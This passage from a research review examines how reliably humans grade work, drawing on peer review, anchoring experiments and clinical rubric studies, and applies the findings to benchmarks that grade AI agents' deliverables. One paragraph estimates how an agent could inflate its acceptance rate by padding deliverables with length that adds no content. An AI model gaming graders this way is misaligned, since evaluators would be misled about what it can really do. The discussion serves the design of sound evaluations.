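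The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so none of them was bad, and an ICC is lower when the works being graded are closer in quality. In the earlier example, differences between works contributed 60 of the 100 units of variance, which gave an ICC of 0.60. If screening out the weaker works cut those 60 units to 10 and left the other 40 unchanged, the ICC would fall to 10/50, or 0.20, although the graders would be as accurate as before.

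Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, measured reviewer reliability in two sets of applications that covered the full range of quality. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 for 2,076 NIH applications and 0.37 for 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only about the top 70 percent of applications, the estimate fell to zero in both sets.

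That test exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues ranked applications by the same scores they then analyzed. Keeping only those with good average scores removes variation due to luck as well as variation in quality. In the Pier experiment, an earlier NIH review had selected the applications. For a rough estimate of the effect there, suppose that a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34 over all applications, quality follows a bell curve, and the NIH funds about the top 18 percent. If the NIH's choice is as reliable as the average of three reviewers, a new reviewer's reliability among the funded applications should be about 0.21. If the NIH picks the best 18 percent without error, it should be about 0.10. Pier's interval includes the second figure but not the first, so the narrow range of quality explains much of the result and possibly all of it.

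Erosheva and colleagues argue that a reliability of zero among top applications doesn't make peer review arbitrary. This is true of the process as a whole, because it can still separate strong applications from weak ones. But when a funder can afford only some of the strong applications, its choice among them may depend largely on who reviews them. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that if different reviewers would probably reverse a decision, the process is unreliable, whatever the cause.

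Their data also show how the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On a seven-point scale, reviewers' scores differed from the mean score for the same application by an average of 0.54 points at the Foundation Dam and 1.00 point at the Kavli Trust. Dam's reviewers were closer together, but their ICC was lower (0.18 compared with 0.26) because Dam's scores were only about half as spread out. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement on European research grants, which may have a similar explanation, since the paper attributes it partly to the high quality of the proposals. Agent evaluators should therefore publish the distribution of grades along with any agreement figure.

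### Why reviewers disagree

Differences in reviewers' severity explain little of the variation in scores. Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts. Quality, meaning whatever reviewers of the same paper agreed on, contributed 1.28 units, each reviewer's severity contributed 0.24 (about 9 percent of the total), and everything else contributed 1.27. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that adjusting every score for the reviewer's severity would reduce disagreement by about 1.5 percent.

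Cortes and Lawrence call the remaining 1.27 units subjective opinion, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so this part also includes carelessness, missed faults and the reviewer's mood. The 1.28 units for quality may also be too high. Under this model, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on a committee discuss the paper and move toward each other, which makes their agreement look like evidence of quality. Huang identifies this convergence as a source of error in the ICLR estimates. In 2021, 24 papers received unanimous but opposite decisions from their two committees.

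Reviewers may also weigh the same strengths and weaknesses differently. One of the Pier team says in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that reviewers were internally consistent but had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that NeurIPS reviewers gave different weights to rigor, clarity, originality and significance, and suggest scoring these separately and combining them by an agreed rule. There is some reason to doubt that this would help, because reviewers in 2014 also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and the correlation between committees was only 0.27, about half of that for the overall score. The coarser two-point scale could account for some of the difference.

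After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for comments. Some of the disagreement arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. But few of these faults were decisive. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw, and it rejected only four papers because of such a flaw.

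The acceptance threshold was a larger source of disagreement. In 48 percent of responses to the same survey, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and the committees didn't really disagree. In 45 percent, the respondent thought their own committee was right, and in 7 percent, the other committee. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and people may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The recommendation forms provide a separate check, because area chairs had marked the decisions that could go either way. Leaving out the splits that reversing a marked decision would have resolved lowers the share of differing decisions from 23 to 16 percent.

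### Bad work and good work

Reviewers seem to agree more about bad work than about good work, but some of the apparent evidence, such as the results from NeurIPS in 2021, doesn't show this. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other, while an accepted paper had a 50.6 percent chance of being rejected. Random decisions would have given 22.7 and 77.3 percent. Both of the committees' figures were about a third lower than that, so they were no better at identifying bad papers than good ones. Rejections were more consistent because there were more of them.

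The same problem affects *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. Pairs of reviewers made the same funding decision on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones, even though their scores were further apart on the poorer ones. This can happen because two reviewers who give scores of 3 and 4 (where 5 is the worst) differ by a full point, but neither would fund the work.

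Erosheva and colleagues provide better evidence. When they included only the highest-scoring applications, measured reliability was zero until they reached about the top 70 percent. When they started from the lowest-scoring ones, it rose above zero at about the bottom 45 percent. Their selection method exaggerates the loss of reliability at both ends, so the difference between the two thresholds is still informative. It may mean that bad applications vary more in quality than good ones.

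Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers and a correlation of 0.22 among 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones. However, accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, so a weaker correlation is expected among them. Citations also measure influence more than quality.

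In contrast, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found that reviewers agreed less when a proposal had weak areas. However, when they graded the proposal again two weeks later, they were more consistent with their own earlier scores for those areas. Together, these results suggest that reviewers agree on rejecting bad work mainly because it is far below the threshold, not because they measure its quality more precisely.

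### What to expect on agent tasks

A reviewer has to judge whether a paper is new and important, while someone grading an agent's work usually has a client's brief and a professional's version to compare it with. Graders should therefore agree with each other more than reviewers do when quality mostly means meeting a specification, but perhaps not when the task is a research plan or an advertisement.

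Severity could be a bigger problem for agent benchmarks than for conferences. The 2014 conference had 1,474 reviewers, so strict and lenient ones largely canceled out. A benchmark with four graders has too few for this to happen reliably, even if severity explains only a small part of the disagreement on each deliverable.

Conferences also accept a roughly fixed share of papers. In 2021 the two sets of committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, but only 99 were the same. Senior chairs at NeurIPS compare decisions across committees and adjust them, and the conference has room for only so many papers, which helps keep the totals close. Agent graders apply an absolute standard with no quota, so a strict panel produces a lower score. The similar totals at NeurIPS therefore don't show that a benchmark's score, which is also an acceptance rate, would be stable when individual verdicts are not.

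Because a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, its threshold also falls among papers of similar quality every year, whereas an agent benchmark's threshold stays the same as agents improve. A simple model shows how this should affect agreement between panels. Suppose the quality of deliverables follows a bell curve, and each panel accepts whatever it judges, with some error, to be good enough. If the correlation between two panels' impressions is 0.56, the model reproduces the 2021 NeurIPS results. The table keeps that correlation and varies only the share of work that panels accept.

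| Share accepted | Agreement between panels | Accepted work that a second panel would reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 96% | 78% | 0.20 |
| 15.8% | 82% | 57% | 0.32 |
| 22.7% (NeurIPS 2021) | 77% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 79% | 13% | 0.34 |

Agreement should fall until agents succeed about half the time, then rise again. The drop from 96 to 82 percent corresponds to the improvement in the best score on the Remote Labor Index. Meanwhile, an acceptance becomes more trustworthy as agents improve. The exact numbers depend on how consistent the graders are, and single graders would probably agree less than these panels.

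Agreement will fall further than this if deliverables become more alike. For example, the critic agent that now checks work on the Remote Labor Index may bring most deliverables close to the acceptance threshold. If the spread in quality halves while graders' errors stay the same, the correlation between panels drops from 0.56 to 0.24. At a 50 percent acceptance rate, two panels would then agree on 58 percent of deliverables, compared with 50 percent by chance. If agents either finish a task well or fail it completely, few deliverables will be near the threshold and agreement will be higher than in the table. Evaluators can tell which is happening by asking graders how close each deliverable is to being acceptable, as METR did with its maintainers.

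## Experiments on anchoring and other influences on graders

When graders see the same misleading information, they can agree more with each other yet be further from the right grade. The best-known influence of this kind is anchoring, in which an earlier number or judgment pulls a later one toward it. Researchers have tested anchoring and several other influences on peer reviewers, teachers and pathologists, but hardly any of the evidence comes from grading the work of AI agents.

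### Where anchors come from

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from whatever number they have and don't adjust far enough.

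In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had once cited on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first had to say whether a paper's quality was higher or lower than a random access code for the survey. The code had a small but statistically significant effect on their ratings, while the paper's real citation count had almost none. In an earlier survey, respondents only typed in the code, and it had no detectable effect. The effect may depend on comparing the paper with the number, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

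People grading agent work encounter anchors that are more plausible than an access code. They may know that the work passed its tests, what score an automated grader gave it, or what verdict a colleague reached. They may have a reference deliverable open, or have just graded a terrible deliverable. Their own first impression can also be an anchor, and it usually forms before they have opened every file.

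Most of these anchors carry some information, so a careful grader should take them into account. Moving toward a colleague's grade is a bias only if the grader moves further than the colleague's accuracy justifies. Researchers can detect this only if they know the right grade or have a comparison group that never saw the anchor.

### A grader's own first impression

In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers stick to a first score after learning that it rested on a mistake. They recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, and had each review the same invented paper in a video call. The paper's main result was an animated chart. Half of the reviewers saw it working, and it showed an improvement of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The others saw it frozen on its first frame, where the improvement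 was only 0.02 points.

After a reviewer in the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that the reviewer had not seen an animation, secretly repaired the page and asked them to reload it. The reviewer could then revise the scores. Blaming a technical fault was a good choice because it gave reviewers no reason to mark the paper down. Without anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the group that saw the working chart from the start.

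The average overall score, out of 10, rose from 5.52 to 5.91, close to the control group's 6.04. The average score for the strength of the paper's evidence, out of 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the control group's 2.35. Neither final difference between the groups was statistically significant.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the overall score. Liu and colleagues planned to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they expected. With the variances they report, a trial of this size had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 points. The frozen chart initially lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points, so the trial could not reliably have detected anchoring even if no reviewer had changed anything. The 95 percent interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.7 points.

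The score for evidence is more informative. Before the correction, a randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64 percent chance of giving a higher evidence score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. After the correction, the chance was 49 percent, with an interval from 38 to 59 percent, which rules out the full original effect but not a smaller one. Reviewers who felt unsure of their judgment may have anchored more. Their revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unsure control reviewers, but each group had only 13 unsure reviewers.

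The reviewers were also told that they had missed something, and graders of agent work usually don't get that help. A grader who forms an opinion of the bathroom redesign from its faked render may never open the 3D model. First impressions can also spread from one criterion to the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in AI models that grade essays. When a model scored several aspects of an essay in one response, a common impression influenced the scores. Asking for each score separately halved the effect in an exploratory test.

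### Scores and arguments from other graders

Other people's scores seem to influence graders more strongly. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which faculty at American medical schools graded research proposals and then saw fake scores attributed to other reviewers, set at random above or below the reviewer's own. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, 47.1 percent of reviewers changed their rating. In a control group that could revise without seeing other scores, nobody did.

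In the trial with the frozen chart, only 28 percent of reviewers changed their overall score, although the paper's main result had become about 20 times larger. The two experiments used different people, scales and materials, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a colleague's score can change a grade at least as easily as new evidence can. Reviewers had good reason to think the fake scores were informative. Because they weren't, every revision made the grade depend partly on chance, and two reviewers who saw the same fake score would have agreed more.

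Discussion exposes graders to each other's arguments as well as their scores, which could lead to herding, where a group follows whoever speaks first. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,544 papers with mixed reviews at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and later invited the most negative one to join. They reversed the order for the other half. Reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

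The requests worked well enough for a fair test. The average opener had initially scored the paper 4.03 out of 6 in the group with positive openers and 2.76 in the group with negative ones. Yet the conference accepted 21 percent of the papers in the positive group and 25 percent in the negative group, the opposite of what herding would produce. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), and its 95 percent interval runs from 8 points lower acceptance in the positive group to 1 point higher.

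This null result is much stronger than the one for first impressions. Not everyone did as the organizers asked, so the share of discussions that the most positive reviewer opened differed by only 44 percentage points between the groups. Dividing the 1-point limit by this difference (0.44) suggests that having the most positive reviewer open instead of the most negative one raises the acceptance rate by at most about 2 points. Senior reviewers later classed only 30 percent of these papers as borderline, so the effect on very close decisions could be larger than this average.

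The trial tested only the effect of speaking order, though, and reviewers clearly did influence each other. During the discussion, the spread of scores for each paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average score hardly moved. Stelmakh and colleagues point to an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) on reviews of hospital care, in which discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other but not with members of other pairs. Pier and colleagues found the same pattern in grant panels. Agreement that graders reach through discussion is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right grade.

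### Suggested scores from AI

Evaluators increasingly have an automated grader's score before an expert looks at the work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well experts correct a wrong suggestion. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also received a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the mark should have been 8 in one version and 2 in another. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either an AI system or a colleague.

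| Suggested mark | Correct mark | Average error in final mark, colleague's suggestion | Average error in final mark, AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The suggestion was 3 points off in every case, and the teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even though finding the correct mark took only simple arithmetic. The AI label made the remaining error 22 percent larger when the suggestion was too harsh, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, but made no significant difference when the suggestion was too generous.

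We can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion, because every teacher saw one. Some may have given a weak student credit for effort, as they would have without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a trial registered for the fall of 2025, includes the missing condition, in which teachers grade without any AI input.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first unaided and then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on screen. The experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, so the suggestions helped overall.

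The AI system's estimates did not help with yes-or-no decisions. One common DNA test requires at least 25 percent tumor cells, and a pathologist's estimate decides whether a sample qualifies. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI system. These changes corrected 29 wrong decisions and overturned 38 right ones. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that the average error would suggest. An acceptability judgment also depends on a threshold, so an evaluator who tests AI assistance should check whether the verdicts are right as well as how close the ratings are.

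On average, experts gave their own earlier judgment a weight of 0.55 in their final estimate and the AI system's estimate a weight of 0.44. This is not necessarily overreliance, since equal weights would be sensible for two independent and equally good estimates. But the weight on the AI estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when experts had only ten seconds per image. Because the assisted round always came second, some of the changes may also be due to ordinary inconsistency or practice.

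### Agreement without accuracy

We can use these weights to calculate how a shared suggestion affects a panel. Suppose each grader scores work out of 100 with an independent error whose standard deviation is 10 points, then averages their score with the suggested one, giving their own a weight of 0.56 and the suggestion 0.44. The table shows the result for suggestions of different quality, with all errors given as standard deviations.

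| Suggested score | Difference between two graders | Error of one grader | Error of three graders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Exactly right | 7.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 15 points off | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 30 points off | 7.9 | 14.3 | 13.6 |

When graders see an AI's suggested score, their disagreement falls by 44 percent whether the suggestion is perfect or 30 points off. A suggestion that is 15 points off makes each grader more accurate but makes the panel's average less accurate, because averaging doesn't reduce the error that graders share from seeing the same suggestion. An experiment on individual graders could therefore support showing them an AI score even when that score would make a benchmark that averages several graders less accurate.

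A good suggestion can help graders. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the type of thinking they require, with suggestions from a model that was right 95 percent of the time. The teachers followed the suggestions and became more accurate.

Scored examples can also reduce a grader's average error without making them better at telling strong work from weak. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI models graded 55 essays. Showing the models marked essays cut their average error from about 13 points to 3, less than the 7 points by which human graders typically differed. But the models still could not rank the essays as the human graders did. They had apparently learned what marks were usual, which is enough to keep the error small when most essays get similar marks. The human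 graders barely agreed on the ranking themselves, so there may have been little for the models to match.

### Length and self-interest

Features of the work can mislead graders too. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten NeurIPS conference reviews from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, taking care to add nothing useful. They then randomly gave each of 458 experienced reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review.

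The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Scoring separate criteria did little to prevent this. The score for whether the review covered everything it should rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and even the score for understanding the paper rose by 0.25. Among the more senior reviewers the overall effect was 0.39 points, but the sample was too small to tell whether they were less influenced by padding.

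An effect of this size, about half a standard deviation of the scores that different people gave the same review, could distort a benchmark considerably. Suppose padding moved graders of agent work equally far, their impressions followed a bell curve, and a single grader was about as reliable as the grant reviewers with an ICC of 0.34. An agent could then raise its acceptance rate from 15.8 percent to about 28 percent by padding its deliverables. Graders may be less susceptible when they have a client's brief, because it tells them what the work has to contain. But an agent can easily produce extra pages.

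In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors scored reviews 1.4 points lower when the review recommended rejecting their paper. They adjusted for the review's length and other people's judgments of its quality, but the recommendations were not randomly assigned, so some harsh reviews may have had faults that only the author could see. Evaluators still have reason to ask what graders stand to gain. For instance, a professional who grades an agent's attempt at work from their own occupation may prefer that it fail.

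### Possible influences in agent evaluations

Existing agent evaluations contain several of these influences, but their effect on the grades is almost entirely unmeasured. For example, METR told the maintainers who graded its code changes that the changes had passed a set of tests. This applied to every change in the main analysis, so there is no comparison group of maintainers who graded without knowing it.

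Graders on the Remote Labor Index compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's version, which is a sensible standard. But an adequate deliverable may look poor beside unusually good professional work, and could look good beside mediocre work. An evaluator could test this by showing graders the same agent deliverable, with a stronger reference for some and a weaker one for others.

GDPval hid the source of each deliverable from graders but warned that writing style could give some models away. The resulting bias depends on how often graders recognize a model and how much recognition changes their verdicts. For example, if experts recognize a model in 40 percent of its deliverables, and this changes its chance of winning those comparisons by 10 percentage points, its overall win rate shifts by 4 points. Researchers could estimate how often experts recognize a model by asking them to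 guess the source after each grading. The effect on verdicts is harder to measure because deliverables with a recognizable style may also differ in quality.

Earlier verdicts can also influence the reference grades that evaluators treat as correct. This may have happened in Trace2Eval, where the developer who set the reference grades had first read two colleagues' grades.

METR's maintainers reviewed several models' solutions to the same issue in successive waves, so their earlier reviews could have influenced later ones. METR checked for this and found that the acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 (an interval of about −6 to 9 points). This is no evidence of drift, but the interval includes a drift of a few points per wave, which would add up over several waves. METR also tested only whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient over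 time, not whether they rate a solution higher after seeing a bad one.

The table sorts the influences by the evidence for them. The last column describes possible effects only, apart from METR's check.

| Influence | Evidence from experiments | Where it could affect agent grading |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's score | Supported: 47% of reviewers changed their rating | Reference grades set after reading other grades |
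| An AI system's score | Supported, with mixed effects on accuracy | Experts who see an automated grade first |
| Length without content | Supported: 0.56 points out of 7 | Long reports and packages of many files |
| Belief that AI produced a suggested grade | Supported for harsh suggestions only | Automated grades labeled as such |
| An irrelevant number | Small effect | Unlikely to matter much |
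| Own first impression | No effect found, but the trial was too small | Opening the render before the 3D model |
| Who opens a discussion | No effect found in a large trial | Panels that discuss their grades |
| Grader's own interests | Observational evidence only | Professionals grading work in their own field |
| Previous deliverable | No drift found by METR, with wide uncertainty | Several agents' versions of one task |
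| Passed tests | Untested | METR's maintainers |
| Reference deliverable | Untested | Remote Labor Index |
| Recognizing the model | Untested | GDPval |

Testing any of these influences on agent work would take more gradings than most evaluations collect. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes and accepted about 40 percent of those that had passed the tests. If telling maintainers that a change had passed raised acceptance from 40 to 50 percent, an evaluator would need about 385 gradings with that information and 385 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

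## Holistic scales, checklists and rubrics in performance assessment

In performance assessment, people carry out a task, such as writing an essay, examining a patient or building a circuit, and a trained grader judges the result. Schools, medical colleges and armed forces have studied errors in this grading for decades. When tasks are short and graders share a standard, they agree much more than peer reviewers do, and one overall grade from an expert can be as reliable as scores on a long list of criteria.

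This research compares rubrics with checklists and global ratings. Rubrics here usually have a few criteria with several levels each. On a checklist, the expert marks whether the candidate did each of a series of things, usually with a yes or no. A global rating is the expert's overall impression, given either as one grade or as grades for a few broad qualities, such as how smoothly a surgeon operates. Only the single grade is strictly holistic.

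### Grading without a shared standard

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 essays by first-year college students, with nine possible grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and each used their own standard. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received at least seven.

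The spread looks extreme partly because there were many readers. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, about the same as for journal peer reviewers. With that correlation, and if each reader's grades had a standard deviation of two steps, the highest and lowest of 53 grades would be roughly seven steps apart. With only three readers, the gap would typically be just under three steps.

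The researchers then looked for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five. One group cared most about ideas, and each of the others about organization, wording, personal style, or mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. Profession did not predict these preferences well, since readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

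With a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the average grade of nine readers would have a reliability of about 0.80. Nine readers who all cared about mechanics would agree more, so an evaluator who recruits graders from one firm or one training program could get high agreement without ranking the work any better.

### What rubrics add

Rubrics are the usual remedy for unreliable grading. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make grading more reliable, especially when they score criteria separately, are specific to the task, and come with example answers, grader training or both. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not make grades valid. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) also found that rubrics can help graders interpret student work in fairly similar ways, but they called for more rigorous studies.

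Exam programs that write a rubric for each task usually also pick example answers and train their graders with them, so if agreement rises, it is hard to tell which of the three caused it. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, compared 63 studies on 14 design features and found that they described their rubrics too inconsistently to show which features matter. Another review, of 46 university studies, found no relation between the type of rubric and the results. However, all 46 studies reported positive outcomes, so there was little variation to explain, and unsuccessful rubrics may have gone unpublished.

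A rubric alone does not ensure reliable grading. In the university studies, the ICC for a single grader ranged from 0.14 in one study to 0.60 in another. The three psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies had ICCs of 0.30 or lower, even though they used a detailed rubric and had practiced together.

Training also has limits when graders have to pass a test. In a 1993 pilot of American school tests, scorers qualified by matching the agreed grades on 16 of 20 sample answers. On all but one of the long mathematics tasks, the qualified scorers then gave the same grade on a four-point scale 60 to 75 percent of the time. An 80 percent pass mark should produce about this much agreement. If two scorers each match the agreed grade 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, both are right on 64 percent of answers, and they will sometimes also agree on a wrong grade. For two graders to agree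 90 percent of the time, each would need to match the agreed grades about 95 percent of the time.

Some critics, including Sadler, think fixed criteria distort judgments of complex work. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reply that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience. Medical educators have tested the question directly.

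### Clinical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination, students or doctors move through a series of timed stations, and an examiner at each one grades how they handle a patient, an actor or a physical model. Regehr and colleagues (1998) used this format to test 53 surgical residents on eight 15-minute simulated operations. Two surgeons graded each operation. One filled in a checklist for that operation and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

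Reliability in this study means how consistently residents scored across the eight stations. It was 0.79 for checklists, 0.85 for global ratings alone and 0.89 for global ratings that followed a checklist. By the standard formula for predicting a longer test's reliability, a checklist exam would need 12 stations to match the 0.85 that global ratings alone reached with eight.

Global ratings also tracked residents' experience better than checklists did. Checklist scores accounted for 58 percent of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the global ratings raised this to 71 percent. Surgeons may have guessed which residents were senior and graded them accordingly. However, the pattern was very similar when Regehr and colleagues used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operations' outcomes. They concluded that filling in a checklist first did not improve the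 global rating.

Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) compared detailed checklists with a true holistic grade, a single overall rating per station. Examiners used checklists for 39 students and the holistic grade for 57 others at the same stations. The two formats were equally reliable, both between graders and between stations.

A systematic review published in 2015 pooled results from 45 studies that used both formats for simulated clinical work.

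| Consistency between | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Graders agreed with each other about equally well in the two formats. Global ratings were more consistent between stations, but the figure for each format comes from only ten studies, and the 95 percent intervals overlap. The 0.92 for consistency between items means that an examiner who gives a candidate a high grade for one quality nearly always gives high grades for the others. This is less impressive than it looks, because the same pattern would appear if the examiner based every grade on a single general impression.

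### Thoroughness and expertise

A checklist gives credit for each step, so it favors candidates who do everything. Experienced doctors often reach a diagnosis in fewer steps because they recognize the pattern. Suppose a checklist for chest pain has 19 items for questions and examinations and one for the correct diagnosis. A student who completes 16 of the 19 but gets the diagnosis wrong scores 16, while a cardiologist who completes only the eight that matter and gets it right scores 9. A global rating lets the examiner give the cardiologist the higher score.

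*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and global ratings. Global ratings correlated weakly but significantly with a knowledge test (0.27), while checklist scores did not correlate significantly with it. Graders also disagreed when scoring the checklist, with an ICC of 0.30 for whether steps were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. Deciding whether a step was timely takes judgment, and a yes-or-no item has no middle grade for doubtful cases.

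Checklists can do much better than this. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound with a checklist of five-level items. The checklist and the global rating both separated physicians by expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, a 22-item checklist for scrubbing and putting on a gown and gloves had an ICC of 0.99 and distinguished novices from more experienced people. Skipping a step in scrubbing is an error however experienced the surgeon is, so the examiner mostly wants to measure thoroughness.

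Agent tasks include both kinds. Migrating customer records resembles scrubbing, because every record has to arrive intact, while writing a research report resembles diagnosis. If the report were graded with a checklist, an agent would get credit for covering every listed topic even if it buried the important finding. This bias may be a bigger problem with agents than with medical students, because the students have only 15 minutes.

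### Tasks matter more than graders

Studies based on generalizability theory show how much of the error in performance assessment comes from graders. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analyzed three sets of school tests and two sets of military job tests. Students investigated which paper towel soaks up the most water or explained a choice of fence for a dog run. Marine riflemen performed tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, and Navy machinists operated equipment in a ship's engine room.

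The first column of figures shows how much of the variation in scores came from people doing better on some tasks than on others, beyond what the tasks' overall difficulty explains. In all four cases, it also includes day-to-day changes.

| Assessment | Variation from person × task | Reliability with one task and one grader | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
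| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Differences in how harshly graders scored, whether overall or for particular people or tasks, contributed nothing or almost nothing to the variation in scores in all five. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained grader may be enough, but that a reliable score takes many tasks. The military examiners marked each step of a task right or wrong, but the mathematics graders gave one holistic grade from 1 (off track) to 6 (outstanding), so this consistency doesn't depend on a checklist.

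Part of the apparent task effect is day-to-day variation. When 26 students did two of the science tasks in May and again in October, only 32 percent of the variation came from lasting differences in which task suited which student. Another 59 percent came from students doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up by the same team, points out that nobody can separate the two effects if each person does each task once. Agent benchmarks with one run per task can't separate them either. But an evaluator can rerun an agent from a clean start, whereas students may remember their first attempt.

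### A holistic grade and three criteria on the same essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* is a recent comparison of LLM and human graders. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese. Two trained exam graders gave each piece a holistic grade from 0 to 6, then separate grades for task completion, delivery and language use.

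The holistic grade had a reliability of 0.81 with all four essays and both graders. The study's variance estimates imply that about 60 percent of the remaining error came from students doing better on some essays than on others. Doubling the graders to four would raise reliability to about 0.84, while doubling the essays to eight would raise it to about 0.87.

The same estimates show how the holistic grade compares with each criterion. "Same essay" is the expected correlation between two graders' scores for one essay. "New essay" is the expected correlation when the second grader scores a different essay of the same type by the same student.

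| Grade | Same essay, stories | Same essay, emails | New essay, stories | New essay, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Task completion | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Delivery | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Language use | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Graders agreed about as well on the holistic grade as on the separate criteria. The holistic grade predicted how a student would do on another essay better than the separate criteria did, perhaps because strengths and weaknesses on particular criteria partly cancel out. An average of the three criteria might predict equally well for the same reason. The estimates are imprecise because they come from two graders and 30 students. The graders' first impression may also have influenced the scores they gave on the criteria afterwards.

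These correlations do not reflect differences in graders' severity, which matter when work is judged against a fixed standard such as acceptance by a client. If differences in severity and in prompt difficulty are counted as error, the reliability of one grade on one essay falls from 0.57 to 0.42 for stories and from 0.53 to 0.44 for emails.

### Why these graders agree more than peer reviewers

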